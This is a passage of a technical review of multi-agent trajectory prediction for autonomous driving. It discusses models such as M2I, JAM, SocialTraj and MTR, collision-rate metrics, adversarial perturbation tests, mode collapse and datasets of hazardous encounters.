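This procedure can exclude a crash at several points. The training labels have no category for two interacting cars when neither yields. If both reach the closest point at the same instant, the rule still labels one as passing and the other as yielding, even if they hit each other. When forecasting, M2I uses only the most probable relation. If it gives a 95% chance that the car on the main road will yield to the merging car, all six predicted futures treat that car as the reactor. The third network may still generate a path on which the reactor brakes too late, but the path has to be likely enough to be included in the final six.

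Zewe (2022) reports in the MIT News article *Anticipating others’ behavior on the road* that M2I was more accurate than competing models, including one from Waymo, and had the lowest overlap rate. However, Sun and colleagues count only overlaps between the two predicted agents, while Waymo's definition also includes other objects in the scene, so their overlap rates can't be compared with official ones. Zewe also mentions that M2I can't represent two agents who influence each other, such as two drivers at a four-way stop who both nudge forward because neither is sure who should yield.

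Joint predictors have since become more accurate. *JAM* (2025) compares methods on the same Waymo task, forecasting two interacting agents for eight seconds. It lists M2I with an average minADE of 1.35 metres and a minFDE of 2.83, and reports lower errors for its own model than for any other method in the comparison. JAM forecasts each agent separately and then uses these forecasts to predict the two together. An experiment with simpler versions shows where the improvement came from:

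| Version of JAM | minADE | minFDE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 1.44 m | 3.49 m | 11.0 ms |
| Separate forecasts, organised by type of movement | 1.04 m | 2.38 m | 11.0 ms |
| Joint forecasts built on these | 0.92 m | 2.03 m | 15.3 ms |

In *JAM*, organising the forecasts by type of movement reduced minADE by 0.41 metres, and predicting the agents jointly reduced it by another 0.12. Covering more kinds of movement therefore helped more than modelling the interaction. The paper's benchmark comparison includes distance errors, miss rate and mean average precision but not overlap rate, so the accuracy gain is not evidence that JAM predicts fewer collisions.

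### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

A model can also estimate how considerate each driver is instead of expecting the same behaviour from everyone. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, borrow a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It is an angle $\alpha$ that describes how someone weighs their own benefit, $R_{\text{own}}$, against that of the people around them, $R_{\text{group}}$:

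$$R_\alpha=R_{\text{own}}\cos\alpha+R_{\text{group}}\sin\alpha .$$

At 0° a driver cares only about their own progress, at 45° equally about their own and others', and at 90° only about others'. Above 270° the driver gains from making others worse off, for instance by blocking them. SocialTraj estimates the angle that best explains a driver's last three seconds of movement and updates the estimate as new readings arrive. A diffusion model then generates the driver's movement over the next five seconds from the estimated angle, the recorded past movement and the ego vehicle's plan.

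The tests used two sets of highway recordings, NGSIM from the United States and HighD from Germany. On NGSIM, SocialTraj had a minADE of 0.28 metres and a minFDE of 0.71 metres, against 0.35 and 0.88 for the best earlier model in the comparison. On HighD, its errors were 0.24 and 0.62 metres, against 0.31 and 0.76. Zhou and colleagues do not report a predicted-collision rate.

They also fixed the angle in advance, so that the model expected the same degree of cooperation from every driver:

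| What the model expects | minADE, NGSIM | minADE, HighD |
|---|---|---|
| No social information and no ego plan | 0.41 m | 0.37 m |
| Everyone selfish (0°) | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| Everyone balanced (45°) | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| Everyone altruistic (90°) | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| An estimate for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

These results complicate the claim by Wang, Xu and colleagues that friendlier forecasts are more accurate in most traffic. Assuming some friendliness improved accuracy, but assuming everyone was altruistic was less accurate than assuming everyone was selfish. The average error differed by only 2 centimetres between assuming selfish drivers and assuming balanced ones, so a mistake about how cooperative people are would barely show up in that measure.

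The estimates need some caution. In one example from NGSIM, a car moving at 16 metres per second changes into a lane where another car is moving at about 7. The estimate for the slower car quickly rises to about 135°, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as strong altruism because that car leaves room for the merge. A driver stuck behind slow traffic might leave the same gap unintentionally. The paper is also inconsistent about which types of driver are possible. Its main text starts the estimate from a range of 0° to 90°, which rules out competitive drivers, but its algorithm listing allows any angle.

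A small part of the accuracy may come from giving the model the ego vehicle's plan. Without the plan, minADE on NGSIM rose to between 0.32 and 0.33 metres. In recordings of human drivers, the only available plan is what the driver went on to do, so the model may benefit from the leak that Tang and colleagues found in Trajectron++.

### Discounting risk in the planner

The assumption that others will cooperate can also enter after the forecast. Probst, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Easy Way Through*, describe the Probabilistic Gap Planner, which guides a robot towards gaps in a crowd. Its forecasts involve no interaction at all, since everyone simply continues in a straight line at constant speed. The planner calculates the risk of a collision along each possible route and then multiplies the risk from each person by

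$$\tau=\frac{\sigma_{0,\text{robot}}}{\sigma_{i,\text{robot}}}\times\frac{\sigma_{0,\text{person}}}{\sigma_{i,\text{person}}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the uncertainty about a position now and $\sigma_i$ the uncertainty at time step $i$. Uncertainty grows with time, so the factor shrinks. The reasoning is that people have more room to get out of the way of a distant collision than of an imminent one.

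With the published settings, and the robot and the person both moving at 1 metre per second, a predicted collision three seconds away counts for about 23% of its original risk. From about five and a half seconds onwards, it counts for a ninth. The discount depends only on speed and time, so it is the same for someone looking at a phone as for someone watching the robot.

Probst and colleagues do not leave safety to this planner, however. It only suggests a direction, and a second planner with a shorter horizon handles the actual avoidance. They tested it with three such short-range planners in a simulated square of 10 by 10 metres, with up to 100 pedestrians:

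| Short-range planner | Collision rate alone | With the gap planner |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Window Approach (expects no cooperation) | 0.25% | 0.24% |
| ORCA (expects others to do half the avoiding) | 0.50% | 0.44% |
| Social forces | 1.34% | 0.89% |

Adding the gap planner reduced collisions in all three cases, and with the Dynamic Window Approach the robot also arrived about a second sooner. The experiment is a limited test of expecting cooperation, partly because the simulated pedestrians followed the social force model and so did avoid others. It also compared only runs with and without the gap planner. A version of the planner without the discount would be needed to find out whether assuming cooperation helped or whether looking eight seconds ahead was enough. Among the short-range planners, the one that expected no cooperation had the fewest collisions.

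### What the standard recordings contain

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are misleading because the makers of the Waymo and Argoverse datasets selected recordings in a way that excluded hazards. The published account of Waymo's selection doesn't support this. Ettinger and colleagues started with a collection of driving data orders of magnitude larger than the final dataset and searched it for interactions, using conditions such as two agents crossing paths within a certain time of each other. They looked for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. They also searched for interactions at close proximity and with high accelerations, where near misses would be found. Their description of the search includes no step that removes dangerous scenes.

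They also summarise how other datasets came about:

| Dataset | Hours | How its makers chose the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | Searched a larger collection for interactions |
| Argoverse (first version) | 320 | Favoured lane changes, turns and intersections |
| INTERACTION | 16.5 | Picked busy places and times, such as roundabouts and rush hour |
| nuScenes | 5.5 | Did not aim for a wide range of complex interactions |

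Three of the four teams favoured difficult traffic over easy traffic. This summary predates Argoverse 2, so it can't confirm or refute the claim for that dataset.

Difficult traffic isn't always dangerous. Driving past a cyclist a metre away at walking pace counts as close proximity, and pulling away briskly from a light may count as high acceleration. Ettinger and colleagues count scenes, road users, cities and kilometres of road, but not collisions or near misses, and their comparison with the other datasets omits these too. Without these counts, nobody can tell how many dangerous encounters a benchmark score is based on.

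Wang, Xu and colleagues appear to be right that the benchmarks contain few hazards, but this is probably because hazards are rare, not because anyone took them out. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, a paper from the self-driving company Waabi, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that none of the widely used open driving datasets provides a separate set of safety-critical scenarios, because such scenarios are rare in natural driving. When they searched a catalogue of real driving logs for abrupt cut-ins, hard braking and similar events, they extracted about 500.

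### Why fewer predicted collisions look like progress

If the recordings contain no collisions, every predicted collision is an error, and lowering the predicted-collision rate, even to zero, brings the forecasts closer to the recordings. One of the synthetic crowds in Kothari and Alahi's tests has a recorded collision rate of 0.0%, so a model that cannot predict collisions would get a perfect collision score on it.

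The defence of these methods starts from the same fact. Real agents rarely collide, so most overlapping forecasts must be wrong. Let $c$ be the share of encounters that end in a collision and $q$ the share for which a model predicts one. At most $c$ of those predictions can be right, so the share of false alarms is at least

$$1-\frac{c}{q}.$$

Suppose 5 of 10,000 encounters end in a crash and a model predicts 300 crashes. At least 295 of these predictions, or 98%, are false alarms. *BiFF* (2023), which presents another joint predictor, warns that overlapping forecasts give the planner unreliable results. If a car brakes for every false alarm, other drivers might hit it from behind.

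Removing false alarms is useful only if the correct warnings remain. Consider three hypothetical models, each tested on those 10,000 encounters with one forecast per encounter:

| Model | Predicted collisions | Real crashes among them | Predicted-collision rate | Collision miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 4 | 3% | 20% |
| Revision 1 | 100 | 4 | 1% | 20% |
| Revision 2 | 100 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

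Developers hope for Revision 1, which has 200 fewer false alarms and no loss of warning, while critics fear Revision 2. Both have the same predicted-collision rate, and their distance errors would barely differ because the four crashes are such a small part of the test. The last column can't be calculated if the recordings contain no crashes.

Benchmarks encourage the second kind of revision to different degrees, depending on which predicted futures they count. Waymo's overlap rate counts only the most confident future, so a model that predicts the other driver will brake can include a crash among its less likely futures without raising its overlap rate. A rate that averages over all predicted futures penalises the unlikely crash, even when its probability is realistic.

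When a test set contains crashes, a model's predicted-collision rate can be compared with the actual rate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion-aware Multi-agent Trajectory Prediction for Collision Avoidance*, recorded traffic in the video game Grand Theft Auto, with 890 collisions among 27,813 vehicle trajectories, a rate of 3.2%. An ideal model would predict collisions at about that rate if the portion used for testing resembles the whole dataset. Their model, which learns patterns of congestion from how soon vehicles would collide at their current speeds, predicted collisions at a rate of 5.3%, compared with 7.5% for a plain LSTM. Its distance errors were also lower. Here the reduction brought the predicted rate closer to the true frequency, but at least 40% of the remaining predicted collisions were still false alarms.

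But a model can produce a realistic overall collision rate without predicting collisions in the right places, and Xie and colleagues do not report how many of the 890 crashes their model predicted. They describe one recorded case in which a vehicle drives aggressively through an intersection and hits another. Two older models' predictions showed no sign of the danger, while theirs predicted that the vehicles would slow down and yield. That would have been good driving, but the vehicles crashed, and a planner using the forecast would have planned for them to make room. The paper presents the prediction as a success.

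## Tests of whether models understand interaction

A model may predict that a driver will brake because it has taken into account another car in the way, or because cars in its training recordings usually brake at that spot. Displacement errors and predicted-collision rates hardly distinguish the two. Researchers have therefore tried altering the information a model receives about other road users, and checking whether its forecasts allow for either of two interacting cars going first.

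### Collisions from a few centimetres

In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) tested six models that predict pedestrians' paths. They picked one person in a scene and searched for a small change to that person's recorded past path that would make the model predict a collision. They counted two people as colliding if their predicted positions came within 20 cm of each other.

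The search could move each past position by up to 20 cm. It ran the model, worked out which shifts would bring the predicted paths closer together, applied them and tried again, up to 100 times. It also chose which neighbour to aim for, and when. Let $d_{j,t}$ be the predicted distance to neighbour $j$ at time $t$, and $R$ the change to the recorded past. In simplified form, the search minimised

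$$\sum_{j,t} w_{j,t}\tanh(d_{j,t})+\lambda\lVert R\rVert ,\qquad \sum_{j,t}w_{j,t}=1 .$$

The weights $w_{j,t}$ gradually concentrate on one neighbour and one moment. The tanh function levels off at large distances, so distant people have little effect on the search, and the last term keeps the change small.

| Model | Predicted-collision rate before | Rate after | Average change to a position |
|---|---|---|---|
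| Social LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional pooling | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The average change was below 5 cm for three of the six models. The last two models used different data or preprocessing from the first four, so their lower rates don't show that they are more robust.

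Errors of this size are realistic. Saadatnejad and colleagues note that leading methods for locating people are off by more than 20 cm on average. But sensor errors aren't chosen to cause collisions, and random noise averaging about 20 cm raised the directional-pooling model's collision rate only to 17.6%. The much smaller changes found by the search raised it to 88.0%. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, caution that results from such attacks may reflect implausible motion rather than a weakness in the model. Jerky tracks explain only part of the effect here. Smoothing the altered tracks lowered the rate from 88.0% to 61.6%, or to 72.0% when the search accounted for the smoothing.

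Any model that extrapolates will be somewhat sensitive to small changes in its input. If a model only repeated a person's last step, moving the last recorded position by 4 cm would move the prediction twelve steps later by 52 cm. The tested models depend heavily on the last position. The social force model of the 1990s also extrapolates, but it has an explicit rule for avoiding others. When Saadatnejad and colleagues gave it the tracks they had altered to mislead the neural networks, it predicted collisions in at most 1.3% of cases. When they gave tracks altered to mislead one network to another network, the second network predicted collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. The comparison somewhat favors the social force model, because nobody searched for changes that would mislead it specifically.

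The networks have learned some collision avoidance. In one example, the search assumed that the neighbours' predicted paths would stay fixed, and it failed because the model changed those paths to move the neighbours out of the way.

Saadatnejad and colleagues then trained the directional-pooling model further on a mixture of original and altered tracks. Under a milder attack, with changes of up to 3 cm, its predicted-collision rate fell from 37.3% to 14.7%. On unaltered tracks it fell from 7.3% to 6.5%, while ADE rose from 0.57 to 0.60 metres. Training with random noise instead had almost no effect.

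### False alarms and missed dangers

Saadatnejad and colleagues treat every predicted collision as a failure, so they seem to want models to predict fewer collisions. Wang, Xu and colleagues seem to want more, because they complain that forecasts are too friendly.

Both can be true of the same model because they concern different scenes. Moving a pedestrian's recorded past positions by 4 cm hardly changes their risk of bumping into someone, so when this raises the predicted-collision rate from 7% to 88%, nearly all the additional collisions must be false alarms. These false alarms also don't help the model anticipate a driver who is looking at a phone.

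A predicted collision is useful as a warning only if it is more common before real danger than at other times. Write $A$ for a predicted collision and $D$ for real danger. Then

$$\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(\text{not }D\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(A\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)} .$$

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and a model predicts a collision in 50% of the dangerous encounters and 5% of the safe ones. A predicted collision then raises the odds of danger tenfold, to about 1 in 100, which might justify slowing down a little. If errors in the tracks make the model predict a collision in 60% of both groups, its predictions no longer help distinguish dangerous encounters from safe ones.

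The perturbation test can't detect when a model overestimates how well agents avoid each other. The social force model does best on the test, even though it predicted no collisions on the unaltered tracks.

The same problem makes the benefit of the extra training uncertain. The training removed false alarms, but Saadatnejad and colleagues did not test whether it also removed correct warnings. A car that shifts sideways by 5 cm every tenth of a second will be 1.5 metres over after three seconds, probably in the next lane. A single jump of 5 cm that disappears in the next reading is more likely to be a measurement error. Training a model to keep its forecasts free of collisions whichever way the track moves could teach it to ignore both the real movement and the error.

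A similar conflict arises with traffic rules. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction* that benchmarks focus on accuracy and should also reward diverse forecasts that comply with traffic rules. If compliance is scored, forecasting that a car will run a red light counts against a model even when the car is about to do it.

### Who goes first

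Omitted futures are easier to count when only two are possible. When two cars meet at a merge or crossing, either can go first, and a forecast can include both orders or only one. Hugenholtz's master's thesis, *Mode Collapse Happens* (2024), used this to measure mode collapse. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues published the results, with some additions, in a 2025 paper of the same name.

A pair of vehicles in nuScenes counted as critical if the two started on separate paths, later shared a stretch of road, and reached it within six seconds of each other. Of 16,756 pairs, 351 qualified, and 41 of these were in the part of the dataset reserved for testing. The definition includes pairs with a comfortable gap of five seconds, so a critical pair is not necessarily a near miss.

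To determine the order, Hugenholtz and colleagues followed the direction $\theta_t$ from one vehicle to the other and added up its changes:

$$\Delta\theta=\sum_{t}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t).$$

At a crossing, the line between the vehicles turns one way if the first goes ahead and the other way if the second does, so the sign of its rotation, $\Delta\theta$, gives the order. Predicting the order is a forecast only while either vehicle could still go first. At each moment, the test therefore simulated one vehicle speeding up while the other slowed down, and then the reverse, with speed changes limited to a comfortable 1.47 metres per second squared. An order counted as possible if the simulated vehicles did not collide, and the test stopped at the last moment when both orders were possible.

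The main model was AgentFormer, a transformer that outputs five joint futures. Hugenholtz and colleagues compared it with a rule that every vehicle keeps its speed and heading, and with an "oracle" that knew which paths the vehicles would take but not how fast they would move along them. The first two columns give the share of all moments tested:

| Model | Most likely future had the right order | At least one future had it | Pairs with the right order missing at the last moment |
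|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 2 of 41 |
| Constant speed and heading | 80.6% | 80.6% | 1 of 41 |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 0 of 41 |

At 10.7% of the moments tested, none of AgentFormer's predicted futures had the vehicles passing in the order that occurred. Its most likely future was also wrong about the order more often than the constant-speed rule, which has no social component. That rule was usually right because the vehicle that passed first was already on course to do so.

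AgentFormer's forecasts improved as the encounter approached. They included the right order from the beginning for 33 of the 41 pairs, and for the other eight they did so consistently from an average of 1.8 seconds before the outcome was settled. But they also became more likely to leave out the other possible order. Over the whole test, the model omitted at least one possible order 69.8% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because an order can be physically possible and still very unlikely. Hugenholtz examined cases in which the model never included one of the orders and found that the vehicles' speeds already made that order improbable.

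The braking limit also makes some failures look more urgent than they were. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 1.47 metres per second squared needs 34 metres to stop, but in an emergency most cars can stop in much less. The order can therefore count as settled in the test while a driver still has time to change it. Hugenholtz found that in some of the cases where the model never predicted the right order in time, the vehicles were still quite far apart.

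Some omissions are inevitable with only five futures, and even the oracle left out a possible order of who goes first 18.6% of the time. AgentFormer left out far more but had the lower best-of-k error, with a joint minADE of 2.86 metres against 3.56. This mismatch between error and coverage is roughly what the arithmetic of best-of-k training would suggest.

For the dispute about friendly forecasts, the test's main limitation is that it can't show whether AgentFormer leaves crashes out, because Hugenholtz and colleagues accept an order as possible only if it avoids a collision. Omitting an order could still be dangerous if the planner relies on a forecast that another car will wait and the car goes instead, whereas the opposite mistake only causes a delay. The published figures don't separate these errors. The sample is also small. Two failures in 41 pairs are compatible with a true failure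 rate from about 1% to 17%, and only six pairs had a full six seconds of forecasts before the outcome was settled.

### Removing irrelevant road users

Models might omit the right future because they rely on the wrong parts of the scene. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Agents*. They asked people to watch Waymo recordings and mark every road user who influenced how the ego vehicle drove. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant. They then deleted the rest from the data and had models forecast the ego vehicle's path. Ideally, the forecast would stay the same, because the deleted road users had not affected the vehicle's driving.

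The average error barely moved. For MultiPath++, minADE rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But improvements in some scenes cancelled out deteriorations in others. If the error rises from 1 metre to 1.5 in one scene and falls from 1.5 to 1 in another, the average is unchanged although both forecasts changed considerably. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each of the $n$ scenes:

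$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{after}}-\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{before}}\big| .$$

By this measure, the error changed by 25% to 38%, depending on the model. It changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres. In one of these, the model correctly predicted the ego vehicle's right turn until the irrelevant road users were removed.

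Removing relevant road users affected the models' predictions more than removing irrelevant ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each, the average change was 0.145 metres for relevant road users and 0.051 metres for irrelevant ones. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found a similar difference in two newer models. Removing relevant road users changed the error by 62% and 73%, while removing irrelevant ones changed it by 13% and 17%.

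Some forecasts ignored the road layout after the deletions, which suggests that the models had been using other vehicles to work out where the road was. Another possible reason is that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data. In that case the test partly measures how models cope with unfamiliar input, though self-driving cars will encounter empty streets. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training reduced the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and also lowered its ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.819.

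Jost and colleagues then measured the effect of each road user separately. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a road user to the scene over every possible order of adding them. Suppose the error is 1.4 metres without neighbours A and B, 1.0 with only A, 1.5 with only B, and 1.2 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.4 metres if A comes first and by 0.3 if B is already there, so A's Shapley value is a reduction of 0.35. B's is an increase of 0.15, so the model would predict more accurately without B.

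Many real road users were like B. On nuScenes, the best-of-five ADE of the QEANet model was 1.32 metres with no surrounding road users, 1.20 with all of them, and 1.11 with only the helpful ones. The last figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because Jost and colleagues needed the recorded future to determine who was helpful, and picking whoever happened to reduce the error in each scene would produce some improvement even if their effects were random. On Waymo's data, the harmful road users mattered much less. The error of MTR, another leading model, was 0.70 metres with everyone and 0.695 with only the helpful ones.

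Jost and colleagues also trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The five copies disagreed about which road users were helpful almost as much as if they had chosen at random. This is hard to explain if the model has learned why drivers react to each other. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because it records only whether each road user made the forecast better or worse, which is close to random for a road user with almost no effect. An earlier study that Jost and colleagues describe, *You Mostly Walk Alone*, found that forecasts depended mainly on the past movement of the person being predicted, and that random dummy neighbours had nearly the same influence as real ones.

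Giving a model the interactions explicitly helps in some cases. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compares several versions of one network. One learned from the data which road users influence each other, another treated all road users as independent, and others used simple rules, such as linking two road users whose paths cross. On nuScenes, the joint prediction error (minADE) was 5.48 metres for the version that learned the links, 4.43 for the independent one and 4.31 for the one with the crossing rule. The first version's results varied widely between training runs, so unstable training was part of its problem.

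Reversing the crossing rule, so that the second car to arrive influenced the first, made almost no difference, with an error of 4.28 metres. Mathematically this makes sense, since

$$P(A,B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B),$$

and a network can describe the same traffic either way. A model can therefore forecast well without representing who is reacting to whom. That becomes a problem when a planner asks how another driver will respond to the ego vehicle, as Tang and colleagues showed with their simulated cars.

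Navarro and colleagues used the labels from *Causal Agents* for a harder test. They trained five models on ordinary scenes, then tested them on the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, after deleting those road users. Average displacement error rose by 24%, but the predicted-collision rate fell by 22%, which made the forecasts look more socially competent. The collision rate may have fallen partly because the scenes contained fewer road users to collide with.

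One of the five was a deliberately simple model that received only the ego vehicle's past, with no map and no other road users. In a test without any deletions, it predicted collisions in 4.8% of scenes, compared with 5.4% to 6.7% for three of the four larger models. Its final error was 10.6 metres, compared with 2.3 to 4.3 metres for those three. Its lower collision rate could not have come from avoiding other road users, because it had no information about where they were.

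## Studies of hazardous encounters

Wang, Xu and colleagues, who argued that forecasts are too friendly, built a dataset in which crashes are common, unlike in the standard recordings.

In one study's recordings of hazards, drivers accelerated, braked and turned harder than drivers in Waymo's data, and staying in lane mattered less to them than avoiding the crash. A model trained on few emergencies will therefore predict calmer movements. As evidence, the study reports that MTR's minADE was 0.516 metres on Waymo's recordings and 1.940 metres on the hazard recordings.

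### Hazards in a driving simulator

Twelve volunteers aged 22 to 43 took part, and one withdrew because of motion sickness. They sat in a full vehicle cab on a moving platform, facing three screens, and drove wherever they liked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each did four half-hour sessions. An algorithm repeatedly picked the nearby vehicle that posed the highest collision risk and made it do something dangerous, such as braking hard or changing lanes recklessly. The volunteer then had to avoid it. These events were at least 30 seconds apart.

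The sessions produced 22.5 hours of driving and 2,088 hazards, of which 1,879 were usable. Cut-ins made up 60% of the usable hazards, rear-end conflicts 22% and merging conflicts 18%. The volunteer crashed in 717 of the 1,879, or 38%.

These figures amount to a hazard every 39 seconds and about 65 crashes per volunteer in two hours. Drivers who face hazards this often will expect the next one, and they know a crash can't hurt them, so they may react differently from drivers on a real road. But the evasive movements came from people rather than an algorithm. Volunteers braked and then steered in 41% of events, only steered in 34%, steered and then braked in 20%, and only braked in 5%.

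### Reserving outputs for danger

Wang and colleagues modified MTR in three ways. The first was to give it an estimate of how dangerous each surrounding vehicle would seem to the driver. The estimate assumes that the driver keeps a constant speed and steering angle, which puts the car on an arc. For an obstacle at distance $s$ along the arc and $t$ to the side of it, the perceived collision probability is

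$$a(s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-t^2}{2\sigma(s)^2}\Big),\qquad a(s)=A\,\frac{(s_{\max}-s)^2}{(s_{\max}-s_{\min})^2}.$$

The constant $A$ sets the peak, and the probability is zero beyond $s_{\max}$, which increases with speed. If $s_{\min}$ is close to zero, an obstacle halfway to $s_{\max}$ on the arc has a quarter of the peak probability. The spread $\sigma$ widens with distance because a driver is less sure where the car will be. The risk is the probability multiplied by a cost, which has a fixed part, a part for the obstacle's kinetic energy and a part for its speed relative to the driver's car.

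The second change was to MTR's outputs, each of which starts from a typical endpoint. Wang and colleagues used 16 endpoints instead of the usual 64 and combined each with three or four risk levels, the highest of which represents a collision. During training, each recording adjusts the combination with the nearest endpoint and risk level. Crashes therefore train separate outputs, whereas in ordinary winner-take-all training a crash may only shift the average of a group of safe trajectories. The third change was to make the model predict future risk as well as future positions.

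The risk levels influenced the forecasts less than you would expect from their names. In the version with three levels, 39% of the forecast trajectories at the lowest risk level contained a crash, compared with 52% at the highest.

### Five fewer missed collisions

Wang and colleagues retrained MTR and several other predictors on the simulator data and compared them with their own model. The numbers of test events in each group below are inferred from the published miss rates, because each rate must be a whole number of missed events divided by the group's size.

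| Outcome of the hazard | Test events (inferred) | minADE, constant speed | minADE, MTR | minADE, new model with three risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 231 | 1.884 m | 0.888 m | 0.752 m |
| Collision within 1 second | 51 | 0.124 m | 0.123 m | 0.101 m |
| Collision after 1 to 2 seconds | 44 | 1.387 m | 0.593 m | 0.470 m |
| Collision after 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 4.891 m | 1.940 m | 1.757 m |

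The new model had the lowest average error in every group. For crashes within a second, MTR was hardly better than assuming constant speed, probably because the driver had no time to do anything.

The collision miss rate, based here on six predicted trajectories, is the result most directly relevant to safety. It was 10.3% for MTR and 7.7% for the best version of the new model. These rates are consistent with a sample of about 194 collisions, of which MTR would have missed about 20 and the new model about 15. Even if MTR also missed all 15 of those, a difference of five cases in the same direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

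The 7.7% miss rate was also the best of eight results on the same events, which Wang and colleagues obtained by trying two to six risk levels and several weights for the risk prediction. The other seven miss rates ranged from 9.3% to 13.4%, some lower than MTR's and some higher. HPNet, another existing predictor, reached 9.2% without any of the risk components.

A model that predicts a crash every time never misses one, so a low collision miss rate doesn't by itself make a good forecast. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the probability of a collision that their model assigned to each event. The average was about 79% when a collision followed and 28% when it didn't. The model clearly distinguishes the two cases, but Wang and colleagues don't give these figures for MTR, so it's unknown whether the new model distinguishes them better.

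A self-driving car also cannot use these probabilities directly, because they depend on how often hazards in the dataset lead to crashes. Crashes follow 38% of those hazards, which is odds of about 0.61 to 1. A forecast of 79% is odds of 3.76 to 1, so the evidence in that scene raised the odds about sixfold. If one in 1,000 similar encounters on real roads ended in a crash, the same evidence would justify a forecast of about 0.6%.

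The size of the test set for these figures is also puzzling, because the three collision groups in the table seem to contain about 137 events, not 194. The average predicted probability over all events was 55%, which is possible only if about 53% of the events were collisions. Wang and colleagues may have counted collisions more broadly in this part of the analysis.

### Why the experiment doesn't test friendliness

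Wang and colleagues retrained MTR on the simulator data before measuring its error there, so the rise from 0.516 to 1.940 metres does not show how a model trained on ordinary traffic performs in an emergency. The two figures come from different versions of MTR, tested on datasets with different roads and drivers. The amount of training data also differs, with about five hours of usable simulator events compared with 574 hours in Waymo's dataset.

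The second figure is also the error for only the hardest of the four groups, the crashes that happened after two to five seconds. MTR's average error over all the simulator events, weighted by the inferred group sizes, is about 0.87 metres, which is 1.7 times the Waymo figure instead of 3.8 times.

The more basic problem is that the argument concerns other road users who do something dangerous, but the models forecast the movement of the volunteer trying to avoid them. An algorithm controlled the dangerous vehicles in the simulator. Each event is centred on the moment when the dangerous vehicle's behaviour became obvious, for instance when its braking passed a threshold. If the forecasts start there, as the grouping by time to collision suggests, the dangerous movement has already begun, and the test measures how well a model predicts someone's reaction to a hazard. Self-driving cars need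 such forecasts, because a driver who swerves to avoid one vehicle may hit another, but the test doesn't show whether a model would have foreseen the reckless lane change.

Wang and colleagues illustrate four hazards with each model's most probable trajectory. In one, every model correctly predicted a collision. In two others the driver escaped, once by changing lanes while braking and once by steering slightly to the right. The new model predicted both escapes, but the older models predicted crashes and so were too pessimistic. The examples don't show overly optimistic forecasts.

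A direct test would run MTR, as trained on Waymo's recordings, on the simulator events without retraining and compare its predicted collisions with the actual ones. Wang and colleagues started some models from weights learned elsewhere, but they trained all of them on hazards before scoring them. The retrained MTR included a collision among its six predicted trajectories in about 90% of the crashes. A standard predictor can evidently learn to forecast collisions from examples, which fits their view that missing data is the problem. The result doesn't show how a model behaves without such examples.

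### Recorded crashes and near-crashes

Trajectories of real crashes are harder to obtain. *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used vehicle trajectories that other researchers had reconstructed from SHRP2, a study that recorded everyday driving with sensors and cameras inside people's cars. The recordings include crashes, near-crashes and safe driving.

Ning and colleagues also estimate risk, but at future moments as well as past ones. Part of their estimate depends on how close two vehicles will come and how soon. If $\Delta p$ is the position of one vehicle relative to the other and $\Delta v$ its relative velocity, the time and distance of closest approach are

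$$t_m=-\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2},\qquad d_m=\frac{|\Delta p\times\Delta v|}{\lVert\Delta v\rVert}.$$

If a car is 30 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the car will be at its closest, 1 metre away, in three seconds. The risk rises as that distance or that time gets shorter. The model roughly forecasts everyone's position after each of the next five seconds, calculates the risk at those moments along 100 typical paths, and learns how much weight to give each moment. It gave more weight to the risk five seconds ahead in crash cases and one second ahead in safe cases.

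On SHRP2, the complete model had a final error of 2.36 metres after five seconds, 29% below the best of the seven older models in the comparison. Those did not include MTR. A comparison with a version that lacked the new components separates dangerous moments from others:

| Recordings and group | Share of cases | Final error without the new components | Final error with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP2, collision within 5 seconds | 5.16% | 2.67 m | 2.51 m |
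| SHRP2, no collision | 90.23% | 2.45 m | 2.36 m |
| highD, collision within 5 seconds | 0.16% | 0.89 m | 0.62 m |
| highD, no collision | 97.49% | 0.44 m | 0.37 m |

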